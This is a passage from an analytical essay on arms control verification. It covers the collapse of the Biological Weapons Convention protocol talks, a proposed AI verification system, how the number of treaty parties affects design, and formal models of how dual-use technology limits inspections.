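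A party with more serious suspicions could have requested an investigation of a facility or of an unusual outbreak of disease. A facility investigation would have needed a majority vote of the organisation's executive council. This was weaker than the CWC's rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it.

### Why the United States rejected the protocol

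On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not support the draft and that further changes would not fix it. He argued that methods that had worked for other weapons would not work for biological ones. Without American support, the talks stopped. That December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the parties suspended their review conference for a year because they could not agree on a final document.

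The United States objected mainly that the protocol would create a false sense of security. A government could make biological weapons with ordinary vaccine equipment, clean it before visitors arrived and point to the visitors' report as evidence of innocence. It could also use a small undeclared laboratory. Visits would therefore burden countries that complied without catching those determined to cheat.

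Supporters of the protocol replied that it could be useful without catching every cheat. A government using a declared vaccine plant as cover would have to keep false records and train its staff to lie to visitors. If it used a secret site instead, it would lose that cover, and a foreign intelligence agency that found the site could ask why the government had not declared it. Some supporters also complained that the visits were weak partly because the United States had opposed stronger ones during the negotiations.

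Both sides could point to Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors there had far greater powers than any in Tóth's draft, yet they took four years to force Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons agents. They got that admission in July 1995, before a senior Iraqi defector revealed more. They had traced imports of growth medium, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply, and found that Iraq had bought far more than its hospitals could use. So inspectors can expose a biological programme, but Iraq is poor evidence that occasional visits arranged two weeks ahead would do so. The better argument for the visits is that they would have made a large programme harder to hide. The 1991 tours of Biopreparat had that effect, because the visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived.

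The United States also wanted to protect its biodefence work. Tests of vaccines and detectors show which germs would get past them, and a foreign visitor to the laboratory might learn this. Tóth's draft would have let hosts hide sensitive information, but American officials did not think this was enough.

In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that a Pentagon agency had bought commercial equipment to see whether it could assemble a small germ factory without attracting attention. Officials said the projects were defensive. But a foreign government could hardly be sure of this, and Washington would certainly have questioned another country that was building germ bomblets. The factory also supported the American argument that small plants are hard to detect.

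American drug companies raised the third objection. For a company that makes vaccines or enzymes, the living organism may be the most valuable part of the process, and a competitor could grow more of it from a tiny sample. The industry's main association opposed random visits but was more willing to accept an investigation based on a specific suspicion. Supporters of the protocol answered that it would let companies refuse sampling, and that OPCW inspectors already visited chemical plants under rules that protected trade secrets.

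Drug companies also had less to gain from cooperating. Trade restrictions and the Iraq scandal had put less pressure on them than on chemical companies, so they could more easily refuse.

### The dispute over exports

The American refusal ended the negotiations, but trade was also an obstacle. Governments had disagreed about it since before the Ad Hoc Group met.

Article III bars parties from helping anyone acquire biological weapons. Article X gives them a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. A fermenter may fall under either article, depending on what the buyer does with it. Exporting countries therefore want to decide for themselves whether to sell it. Since the 1980s, many of them have coordinated their export licensing through the Australia Group, an informal club.

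Iran, Cuba and several other countries argued that the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, discriminated against developing countries that had joined the BWC in good faith. They wanted the proposed inspection protocol to limit export controls or at least let buyers challenge refusals. The United States and its allies feared that this would make it easier for countries planning to cheat to buy equipment. Iran and its supporters had a reasonable complaint, because the BWC promises access to peaceful technology. But without inspectors, an exporter has little way to check how a buyer uses a fermenter, so it is more likely to refuse the sale.

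The dispute over transfer controls has outlasted the protocol. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the American security organisation NTI, describes them as one of the most contested subjects in the current talks. In August 2026 India tried to find a compromise, partly by borrowing language from the CWC. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates agreed on one paragraph about restrictions after rewriting it to recall what earlier conferences had accepted.

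### Forms, a small office and a list of experts

The parties expanded the BWC's confidence-building forms in 1991 and revised them in 2011, and the United Nations General Assembly has called on them to submit the forms. Roughly half do in a typical year, up from about a third in the mid-2000s. A government that doesn't submit a form may simply be short of staff.

Bhutan, a small state, says that the main obstacle to filing the forms is a lack of resources, not of political will (CBW Events, 2025). Some delegations think governments should have to submit the forms, while others regard them as voluntary. More detailed questions would make the forms more useful, but fewer governments might submit them. Russia wants to discuss adding information on military laboratories abroad, a subject it has pressed since its accusations about Ukraine.

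The forms go to the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which the convention's parties created in 2006. It had three staff until the 2022 review conference added a fourth. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes Outcome Document for Biological Weapons Convention's Ninth Review Conference* calls the result "modestly reinforced". The unit organises meetings and helps governments find assistance, but it has no authority to judge whether parties are complying.

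Under a 1980s mechanism, the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged attacks with chemical or biological weapons at the request of any member state. The Security Council cannot veto the start of an investigation. But the Secretary-General has no standing team and must assemble one from experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. The UN has used the mechanism for alleged chemical attacks, including those in Syria in 2013, but never for a biological one. The mechanism covers only the use of weapons, so the UN could not have used it to investigate Biopreparat's factories.

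### Talks about holding talks

After 2001 the parties discussed subjects such as laboratory safety and disease outbreaks, but mostly avoided verification. In 2022 their Ninth Review Conference set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference, later told delegates that it had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock", according to CBW Events.

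The working group's draft report would create two permanent bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to help countries use biology peacefully. It would also start another round of talks, open to all parties, on how to verify compliance. According to The Trench, the mandate for those talks includes possible legally binding measures. Adopting the report would give governments a forum to negotiate about inspectors, but would not create any.

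Many delegations broadly agree that verification would begin with governments collecting data on laboratories and production plants and declaring it to an international body, which would evaluate it. They have not settled what would happen next, or how certain the body would need to be before it accepted that a party was complying. Some want to start from the work of VEREX and the Ad Hoc Group, while others want to start afresh. Several have suggested new practice visits, which might at least show what visitors can learn from modern plants.

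The proposed talks on verification would take 20 working days a year and cost roughly $600,000. CBW Events calculates that this is about 30% of the BWC's annual budget, and estimates that all the first steps to strengthen the treaty would cost two to three times the current budget. These sums are small compared with the OPCW's budget, but many governments refuse any increase in their contributions to international bodies.

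A more serious obstacle is that every party has to agree. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats the rule that the group must adopt its conclusions by consensus. Iran and Russia have repeatedly used this rule to hold up decisions. In December 2024 Russia blocked a plan for a special conference that could have approved the two permanent bodies early. Some delegations now worry that the verification talks would give every participant a veto too.

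### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called the declaration unexpected, and it seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verifying the treaty.

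Trump did not explain what the system would do, and his administration published no paper setting it out. CBW Events warned that a shared system might have to be trained on secret national information, which could then leak, and that governments might not trust its conclusions if nobody could see how it had reached them. A country accused of making weapons on the basis of those conclusions would presumably demand to know the reasons.

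American officials gave more detail at an event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The programme, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed a discussion of how AI could help combat biological weapons. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state who later defended the end of New START, suggested using AI to help governments fill in their confidence-building forms, flag worrying research and monitor supply chains. It could also help screen orders for synthetic DNA, to stop criminals or terrorists from buying the ingredients of a dangerous germ.

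These could all help, particularly a small government that struggles with the forms. But none of them would let one country check what another was doing in a closed laboratory. The Trench notes that DiNanno discussed verification only in his last paragraph, without connecting it to AI, and that the speakers avoided questions about how well such a system would work. The United States submitted no paper on the idea to the working group that month, although the group was discussing verification.

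The proposal may still have some political value, because a government that wants AI to verify the BWC can no longer easily say that the treaty can't be verified. So far this has not made the United States easier to negotiate with. In August 2026, Washington raised questions about language on "legally binding" verification. China had called for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism in November 2025.

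### The road to the Tenth Review Conference

The working group hoped to finish in December 2025 but ran out of time. Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that was supposed to act on the group's report. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) says the chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, called an extra session for February 2026. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) describes "modest progress" on the last day of that session, but the group adopted only a procedural report.

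In August 2026 delegates met for another week. Meyer opened the session by citing recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and warned that the technology was advancing faster than governments' ability to prevent its misuse. On the first day some delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks, and Meyer ended the meeting early. The pace then improved, and by the end of the week delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text, including almost all the points that the future verification talks would cover.

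That percentage overstates how much is settled, because all agreement is provisional until the parties adopt the whole report. Their remaining disputes include export restrictions and when decisions need consensus. Bencini, who was leaving Geneva, told delegates he was optimistic but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026) lists the group's last session for 7–11 December 2026. The parties' annual meeting, scheduled for 14–16 December, is due to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. If that conference approves the verification talks, the talks would have about 80 working days before the next review conference, due in 2032. The Ad Hoc Group had more than six years and a mandate to write a binding treaty, but it did not produce one that every government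 would accept.

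## How does the number of capable actors shape a treaty?

The BWC's parties decide by consensus, so any of 189 governments can block a decision, whereas SALT I needed the consent of only two. Most theorists of cooperation would expect cooperation to be harder under the BWC. The arms control record only partly supports this expectation. The number of actors helps explain who verifies compliance, but it is a poor predictor of whether a treaty allows inspections.

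### Why numbers should matter

If each government independently had a 99% chance of accepting a draft treaty, two governments would both accept it 98% of the time, nine would all accept it 91% of the time, and 189 would all accept it only about 15% of the time. The real odds are better because many governments follow a regional group or a powerful ally. But a consensus rule that causes little trouble between two states can still stop a large group from reaching agreement.

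Large groups also have trouble getting members to contribute to a shared benefit. In the classic account of this problem, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that each member's share of the benefit may be too small to justify the cost, so members leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. Punishing a state that breaks a treaty raises the same problem. Suppose sanctions cost the state imposing them 10 and produce security worth 60, split equally among all parties except the violator. With three such parties, each gets 20, so any of them would benefit from imposing sanctions alone. With thirty, each gets 2, so nobody acts, although the group would come out 50 ahead.

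Olson allowed for an exception when one member has so much at stake that it will bear the whole burden itself. The United States came close to doing this when it pressed South Korea to give up a reprocessing plant.

Having more parties also makes retaliation harder. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) starts from the fact that no world government can make states keep their promises, so states must rely largely on responding in kind. In a two-party treaty, retaliation affects only the violator, as when the United States withheld New START data from Russia in 2023. In a larger group, a state that rearms to punish one violator also threatens parties that have kept the treaty. No government, for example, could sensibly have answered Syria's sarin attacks by making sarin. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke described the same difficulty among three states, where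 two can punish the third only by suspending cooperation with each other.

Oye's remedy is to break large problems into dealings between two parties. This works for some problems, but *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) points out that others need action by everyone. A chemical weapons ban between two states does not protect either from a third. The paper also notes that adding members can sometimes help. Two rivals may reject a deal because any advantage for one is a loss for the other, but in a larger group a state that does badly against one neighbour may do well against another.

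This leaves open which actors to count. At least five states had nuclear weapons in 1972, yet SALT I bound only two, because the British, French and Chinese arsenals were too small to upset a deal between the superpowers. Koremenos and colleagues count everyone whose actions affect others or who is affected by others' actions, and also consider how unequal these actors are. They observe that on many issues only a few states determine the outcome.

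That inequality can shrink, as it did when China built up its missiles outside the INF Treaty. The Washington Examiner's *A farewell to arms control* quotes President Trump suggesting a different agreement, "adding China and others". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) also published a call for multilateral rather than bilateral agreements. But a third capable state does not automatically make bilateral agreements useless, and War on the Rocks criticizes the idea that only one of these two formats can work.

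### Counting the pairs

If every party to a treaty checks every other, *n* parties form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Two parties make one pair, nine make 36, and the CWC's 193 make 18,528. If each CWC party sent one inspection team a year to every other, there would be 37,056 visits a year, compared with the 200 industry inspections the OPCW planned for 2025.

An international inspectorate needs one relationship with each party, so a treaty with 193 parties requires 193 relationships. If the parties inspected each other instead, each pair would need its own relationship. With three parties, both arrangements require three relationships. With four or more, the inspectorate requires fewer, and the difference grows quickly as parties join.

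The figure of 18,528 exaggerates the problem, because many pairs of countries, such as Bhutan and Panama, have little reason to inspect each other. In practice a few suspicious governments would do most of the checking. Every other party would then have to rely on what those governments chose to reveal, and many would not trust an American or Russian accusation without independent evidence. A joint inspectorate can give everyone the same findings, and a factory owner has to receive only one team.

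Nuclear exports are an example of this shift. The United States at first used its own inspectors to check reactors it had supplied under bilateral agreements. In the 1960s, it began handing this work to the IAEA.

Koremenos and colleagues describe a model by Jonathan Bendor and Dilip Mookherjee in which many actors can cooperate without a central body, but even a little uncertainty about who is cheating makes this cooperation fragile. A central body that monitors members and expels cheats can sustain more cooperation. Expulsion is poorly suited to arms control, though, because an expelled state would be free of the treaty's limits.

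### What the theory predicts about design

Koremenos and colleagues turned arguments like these into conjectures about how states design international institutions. They then asked other scholars to test the conjectures in eight case studies, and reported the results in *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001). Five conjectures concern the number of actors or the inequality among them:

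| Conjecture | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More actors lead to wider scope | A more varied group has more issues to trade against each other | No case study tested it |
| More actors lead to more centralization | One central body costs less than many separate dealings | Two studies supported it |
| More actors leave each with less control | Too many vetoes cause paralysis | One study contradicted it |
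| More unequal contributions lead to more unequal control | States that matter most demand more say | One study gave weak support |
| More actors lead to less flexibility | Renegotiating with many parties is slow and costly | One study supported it |

The contradiction came from a study of international aviation, where governments kept their individual control even as more of them took part, because air transport mattered to them for security and national prestige. The weak support came from the European Payments Union, a scheme for settling trade debts after the Second World War. The United States, which supplied the hard currency, obtained majority voting on the managing board, but each European government could still veto the board's decisions in another body.

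Four of the five tests favoured the conjectures about number, but this support is weaker than it seems, because none of the eight studies was about a treaty limiting weapons and the contributors tested only the conjectures that bore on their cases. Koremenos and colleagues conclude that the number of actors played only a modest role. The conjectures about uncertainty over other states' behaviour, their preferences or the state of the world had much stronger support, with 13 of 14 tests confirming them.

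The arms treaties offer a further, rough test. They fit well on scope, since the missile treaties dealt with weapons and defences against them, while the NPT, BWC and CWC also promise members access to peaceful technology. The IAEA and the OPCW fit on centralization, but the BWC does not.

The BWC also does not fit the prediction about control, because every party has kept a veto. The CWC fits much better, since no single member can block a challenge inspection. It even gives some states more influence by reserving a number of Executive Council seats, as a rule, for the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions. But each Council member has one vote, including the United States, which is supposed to pay about a fifth of the OPCW's budget.

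The evidence that treaties with more parties are less flexible is mixed. SALT I was to last five years and New START ten, with one possible extension of five, so the two governments had regular occasions to renegotiate. The BWC and CWC have no expiry date, and the NPT's parties removed theirs in 1995. But the ABM and INF treaties, which had only two parties, had no expiry date either. Large treaties are also about as easy to leave as small ones, since New START, the NPT, the BWC and the CWC all require roughly three months' notice. Koremenos and colleagues expected this exception, because a state can withdraw without renegotiating anything.

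### The same weapons with few parties and with many

Comparing treaties on the same type of weapon removes some of the differences between technologies. This works least well for nuclear weapons, because the missile treaties limited large objects that two governments already owned, while NPT inspectors look for missing material in civilian plants. Even so, the treaties differ strikingly in form. Under the missile treaties, the two rivals checked each other and had broadly similar duties, whereas the NPT relies on an international agency and gives five states a special status.

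Argentina and Brazil offer a closer comparison. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to account for their nuclear material. Inspectors from each country visit the other's plants and check the same kind of material that the IAEA inspects around the world. The two countries also accepted IAEA inspections, presumably because mutual checks would not have reassured anyone who feared that they were colluding.

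The 1990 US-Soviet accord on chemical weapons set an equal ceiling for both countries and provided for reciprocal visits. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature less than three years later, instead imposed a total ban and created an international inspectorate.

The number of capable actors affected how much of its chemical arsenal the United States offered to destroy. In September 1989 President Bush told the UN that the United States would destroy 98% of its stockpile within eight years of a treaty taking effect if the Soviet Union joined. It would destroy the rest only once every country capable of building chemical weapons had joined. A two-party accord could not bind other capable states, so keeping a reserve made sense if they might stay outside. Bush dropped the condition in May 1991, well before all those states had joined, and concern about them did not prevent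 a total ban.

The CWC also shows that a treaty with many members can impose the same obligations on all of them. It has no exception like the NPT's for five states, because the major powers were willing to give up their chemical weapons.

Biological arms control gives the least support to the idea that having few parties is enough. The Trilateral Process involved three states but only two sides, with Britain and the United States on one and Russia on the other. Its members began visiting each other's sites within about a year of agreeing to. The Ad Hoc Group, which was open to all BWC parties, never carried out an inspection. A small group could therefore start faster, but the Trilateral Process still broke down over military laboratories, where access mattered most.

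Timing complicates all these comparisons. Edelman (2021), in *Arms Control*, notes that many arms controllers look back on 1988 to 1998 as a "golden era", and that it produced multilateral agreements as well as bilateral nuclear ones. SALT I and the BWC both date from 1972, and neither provided for inspectors, although SALT I had two parties and the BWC was open to every state. The INF Treaty of 1987 and the CWC of 1993 both provided for intrusive inspections, although they too had very different numbers of parties. The main change between 1972 and 1987 was that the Soviet Union became willing to let inspectors in. The NPT does not fit this pattern, since it introduced inspections in 1968, but it did not oblige the superpowers to accept any.

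### What larger samples of treaties show

Three pairs of treaties cannot settle much, so studies with more cases are useful. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) introduces a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Researchers coded each agreement for the problems it was meant to solve, such as incentives to cheat or uncertainty about what other states were doing. A random sample is a big improvement on the 2001 case studies because it includes obscure treaties that nobody would have picked to illustrate a theory.

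*When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos 2008) examined treaties registered with the United Nations and found that almost half delegate some task. States were more likely to delegate to an outside body, such as an existing court, when an agreement had more parties and when those parties were more varied. This is the best statistical support for the idea that having more parties encourages centralization. But states most often delegated the settling of disputes, which is a different task from inspecting factories.

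The number of actors seems to matter less for whether a treaty provides for monitoring. According to Koremenos (2016), in *Monitoring provisions*, 60% of the sampled agreements, and 89% of those on disarmament, provide for some form of monitoring. Her main explanation is uncertainty about behaviour. States ask for monitoring when they cannot otherwise tell whether their partners are complying, which can happen with any number of partners. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of the same book, adds that 63% of disarmament agreements formally involve an international organisation in monitoring, compared with under a quarter of other security agreements.

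The most direct study of how the number of parties relates to verification is an undergraduate thesis, *21st Century Trust Issues* (Moheb, 2021), so it deserves some caution. It scores 45 arms control agreements from 1925 to 2010 on a scale from zero to five, with one point for each type of verification an agreement includes: satellites and other national technical means, exchanges of information, automatic monitoring equipment, inspections that the host can refuse, and inspections that it cannot.

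Moheb expected larger agreements to have more types of verification. Across the whole sample, however, each extra party was associated with about 0.004 fewer types, or about three-quarters of one type fewer for an agreement with 193 parties than for one with two. This result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.146), so it is compatible with no relationship. When she drew separate trend lines for regional and worldwide agreements, both sloped upwards, but she reports no significance test for those slopes.

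Some of Moheb's other results fit better with the shift from mutual checking to an inspectorate. Agreements with more parties were less likely to rely on national technical means, which makes sense because few states own spy satellites. Agreements that gave a role to an independent body were 35 percentage points more likely to include inspections that the host could refuse. But she ran many regressions on a small sample, and a few significant results could easily have appeared by chance.

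The study's design has deeper problems. The score treats a promise not to interfere with satellites as equal to a right to enter a missile base. Many of the bilateral agreements were between Washington and Moscow, so it is hard to separate the effect of having two parties from the effect of the Cold War. Moheb also counts every state that ever joined, even though a country that joined the BWC in 2005 can't have influenced its design in 1971.

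Koremenos and Moheb also count parties rather than capable actors. In their data, a treaty that only five states could violate looks the same as one that fifty could violate if both have 190 members.

Lippert scored the degree of delegation in European conventional arms agreements since the First World War and found that it correlated only weakly with their success. Success correlated strongly with the involvement of outside states and international organisations, perhaps because they helped or because they preferred to join agreements that already looked promising.

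### Treaties also change the number

A small number of capable actors can make a treaty easier to reach, but treaties can also keep the number small. Koremenos and colleagues warn that the members chosen for one institution may determine who has a say in later negotiations.

When the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had long-range nuclear weapons on their territory. If they had kept them, a successor treaty with Russia and the United States would have needed five parties, or ten pairs of countries, instead of two parties and one pair. New START could be a two-party treaty partly because earlier treaties had removed these three countries as potential parties.

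Export controls work earlier, by making it harder for a state to become capable. They work better where a weapon depends on a bottleneck, such as fissile material, than where many civilian firms make the equipment. Even then, they probably delay a determined government more often than they stop it for good, as Pakistan's centrifuge program suggests.

A treaty can increase the number of actors able to make a weapon while limiting the number that have one. The NPT promises its members access to civilian nuclear technology, and Japan has built enrichment and reprocessing plants under safeguards. It could probably make a bomb much faster than most countries, but has not. The CWC eliminated declared chemical weapons stockpiles but left dozens of states able to make new ones.

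The missile treaties had only two parties partly because the NPT, export controls and American pressure had kept other states from building large arsenals. This makes it hard to know how much having so few parties helped the negotiations. A government that sees only two or three capable actors in a new field cannot assume that the number will stay that low while it negotiates.

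## How does dual-use technology limit what a treaty can verify?

In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles and bombers. They had also been negotiating over anti-satellite weapons, but those talks failed. The technology is a more likely explanation for the difference than the number of parties, which was the same in both negotiations. A missile silo is hard to mistake for anything else, but a spacecraft that can repair satellites can also be used to destroy them.

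### What inspectors learn by accident

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals in an arms race don't save money by agreeing to the outcome the race would produce, as they could in principle. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete because a state that isn't cheating could prove it by letting the other side's inspectors go wherever they liked. There must also be some reason why states refuse such inspections.

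Coe and Vaynman argue that the access needed to prove compliance can also expose a state to attack, a problem they call the *transparency–security trade-off*. For example, an inspector who searches a base for banned missiles may learn where its defences are weak. An agreement must allow enough access to detect cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

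In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other watches it. If the watching state detects a secret programme, the deal ends. When it relies only on its own spies and satellites, a deal is possible if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ[*W* − *V*]

The right side is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is what a cheat risks losing. The symbols mean:

- δ: how much the next period's benefits count today, where 1 would mean as much as today's
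- λ: the probability that one period of secret work produces the weapon
- τ: the probability that the other state detects secret work that has not yet succeeded
- *S*: the surplus, or what the two states together gain from having a deal
- *k*: the cost of one period of secret work
- *W*: what the cheating state can expect once it has the weapon
- *V*: what it can expect if the deal collapses before it has the weapon

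The other state can find out about the cheating in two ways. If the work succeeds, which has probability λ, the cheating state reveals the weapon to get a better bargain. If the work has not yet succeeded, the other state's intelligence services detect it with probability τ. The total probability that the other state finds out is λ + τ(1 − λ).

As an example, let δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, *k* = 0.05, *S* = 0.3 and *W* − *V* = 3, on a scale where everything in dispute is worth 1 per period. The temptation to cheat is then −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.235. The left side is at least this large only if τ is at least about 0.81, which means the other state needs roughly an 81% chance of detecting secret work in any one period.

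The required chance of detection depends heavily on how much the weapon is worth. If *W* − *V* is 2 instead of 3, a 43% chance is enough, and if it is 1, 6% is enough. American and Soviet officials disagreed about how much biological weapons were worth, so the Americans could consider the BWC safe without inspectors even if the Soviets thought it was worth breaking.

Coe and Vaynman also infer that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons give a cheater less advantage when the other side already expects it to have a hundred. But a ban makes cheating easier to prove, since finding a single banned weapon is enough, as with missiles under the INF Treaty.

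Dual use affects the condition mainly through τ. A satellite photograph of a chemical plant cannot show whether the plant makes pesticide or nerve agent, so someone usually has to go inside to find out.

### When access becomes dangerous

Admitting inspectors raises τ, which makes secret cheating less attractive. But a deal with inspectors must also meet a second condition:

1 + δ*M* − *k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

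Here *M* is the value the monitoring state can expect if it attacks or starts an arms race using what its inspectors have learned. The inspected state can also leave the deal, by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The left side adds the value of these two options to the 1 at stake in the current period. The right side is the value of everything in dispute, now and in the future. If the left side is larger, no division of the benefits can persuade both states to keep the deal.

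With δ = 0.95, the right side is 20. If the inspected state can expect 11 with the weapon and 8 without it, *M* can be at most about 11.75. The surplus in the earlier example was 0.3, so the monitoring state could expect 20 − 8 − 0.3 = 11.7 without a deal. Inspections could therefore improve its prospects in a conflict by only about 0.05 before the deal became impossible. A larger surplus would allow a larger improvement.

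Inspectors need a minimum amount of access to deter cheating, but the inspected state can safely allow only a limited amount. If inspectors need more access than the state can safely allow, no inspection scheme will work.

In the model, the two states could always find a deal if inspections revealed only whether each was complying, however tempting the weapon. This result assumes that a state can make only a little progress before its rival notices and responds. In the example, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 rules out a deal even if the rival detects every attempt.

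The danger of an inspection depends partly on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Inspectors check the first by visiting a few large plants that work slowly. They might have to visit many military bases to check the second, where weapons work could pass for tests of conventional explosives. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, inspectors monitored reactors and centrifuge plants much more closely than military bases.

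The Soviet Union's behaviour also suggests that it worried about particular secrets and did not object to inspection on principle. Coe and Vaynman note in the appendix to their study that it accepted on-site inspections under the 1959 Antarctic Treaty while refusing them at home. Inspectors in Antarctica were unlikely to learn much about Soviet missiles.

### Why Iraq kept inspectors out

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of a state for which the minimum access needed for verification was too dangerous. American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, so the United States doubted it could detect a new one without inspectors. Iraq also still had scientists who knew how to build nuclear weapons, and could have restarted the programme quickly.

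After the 2003 invasion, an American-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, found that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein had planned to resume them once sanctions ended. His government had obstructed inspectors for years, even though they would have found very little.

Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was protecting himself. The United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspectors touring one would also learn how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office posed the same problem because it had concealed the weapons programmes and also ran his personal security.

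Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

The recordings are good evidence of what Saddam feared. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off, because Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. That conclusion is less certain, because the United States was already trying to remove Saddam and might not have accepted a clean report as final. Inspectors would also have had to stay indefinitely, because Saddam meant to restart the programmes later.

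An international inspectorate could in theory avoid the trade-off by telling other governments only whether a state has complied. But the inspected state must believe that the inspectorate can keep foreign spies out of its teams. Iraq, where the inspectors worked for the United Nations, had good reason to doubt this.

### Two kinds of dual use

Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so calling a technology "dual use" reveals little about whether a treaty can control it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) distinguish two properties of these technologies.

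The first is *distinguishability*, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by a technology's physical features, how firms or armies develop it, how armies deploy it and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. Warships are easy to tell from cargo ships because of their big guns and heavy armour. Military biotechnology is hard to tell from civilian because the same equipment can grow germs for a vaccine or a weapon.

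The second factor is *integration*, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It depends on how many uses the technology has and how much each additional unit costs. Integration is low for long-range rockets, which are expensive and have few uses, and high for drones, which are cheap and have many.

If a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need more access. If armies and companies use it widely, that access is more dangerous, because inspectors are more likely to see unrelated secrets. To verify a limit on armed drones, for instance, they might have to enter a civilian drone factory, where they could learn about commercial products and how quickly the country could produce military drones in a war. Combining the two properties gives four predictions:

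| | Niche technology | Widespread technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Best prospects for a treaty. Two episodes: long-range rockets after 1970 and spacecraft before 1970 | Treaties are possible if states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections. Sixteen episodes, including warships, aircraft and explosives |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Treaties are possible if states accept intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities. Six episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology | Treaties should fail. Five episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology after 1953 and spacecraft after 1970 |

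Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. To test the predictions, they tried to list every technology that states have used in the modern era as a weapon or to carry one. They found 24, some of which changed enough over time to count more than once, for a total of 29 episodes.

They left out components such as semiconductors, which made their test harder to pass. Semiconductors are widespread and hard to sort into military and civilian types, and no arms control treaty limits them, so including them would have seemed to support the theory. But states have had little reason to want such a treaty, which could also explain why none exists.

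Nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses, but inspecting it reveals little about a country's other military capabilities. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so satellites cannot establish which one a country is making. But an inspector inside the plant learns little about that country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military danger. They also saw a benefit in inspections, which would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

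A victor can impose inspections on a defeated state even when dual-use technology makes them unattractive. After the First World War, Allied inspectors monitored German industry, where many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods. One firm, Rhein-Metall, was able to produce artillery under the guise of railway work. The inspectors responded with repeated surprise visits, which Vaynman and Volpe say Germany had little choice but to accept.

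### The same states and different weapons

If the number of parties mattered most, the same states should have similar success with different weapons. They often have not.

In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships, without any inspections. The great powers also discussed limiting armies and air forces between the wars, but reached no agreement. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open where spies could watch. Factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to making bombers in much less time, and conscription gave France a large reserve of trained mechanics that its air force could call up in an emergency.

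Inspections might have solved this, and the British and French thought Allied supervision had worked in Germany. But in 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspectors would discover how far some of Britain's stocks of war material had dwindled. Britain had guaranteed France's security against a German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop believing in the guarantee if it learned about what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Similarly, the United States did not want Japan to learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

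The superpowers' missile negotiations show that the prospects for an agreement can change even when the parties stay the same. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive on-site inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials privately doubted that the United States could accept them either, partly because visits to check re-entry vehicles might reveal how American warheads worked. In 1972 the two governments signed SALT I, which did not provide for on-site inspections.

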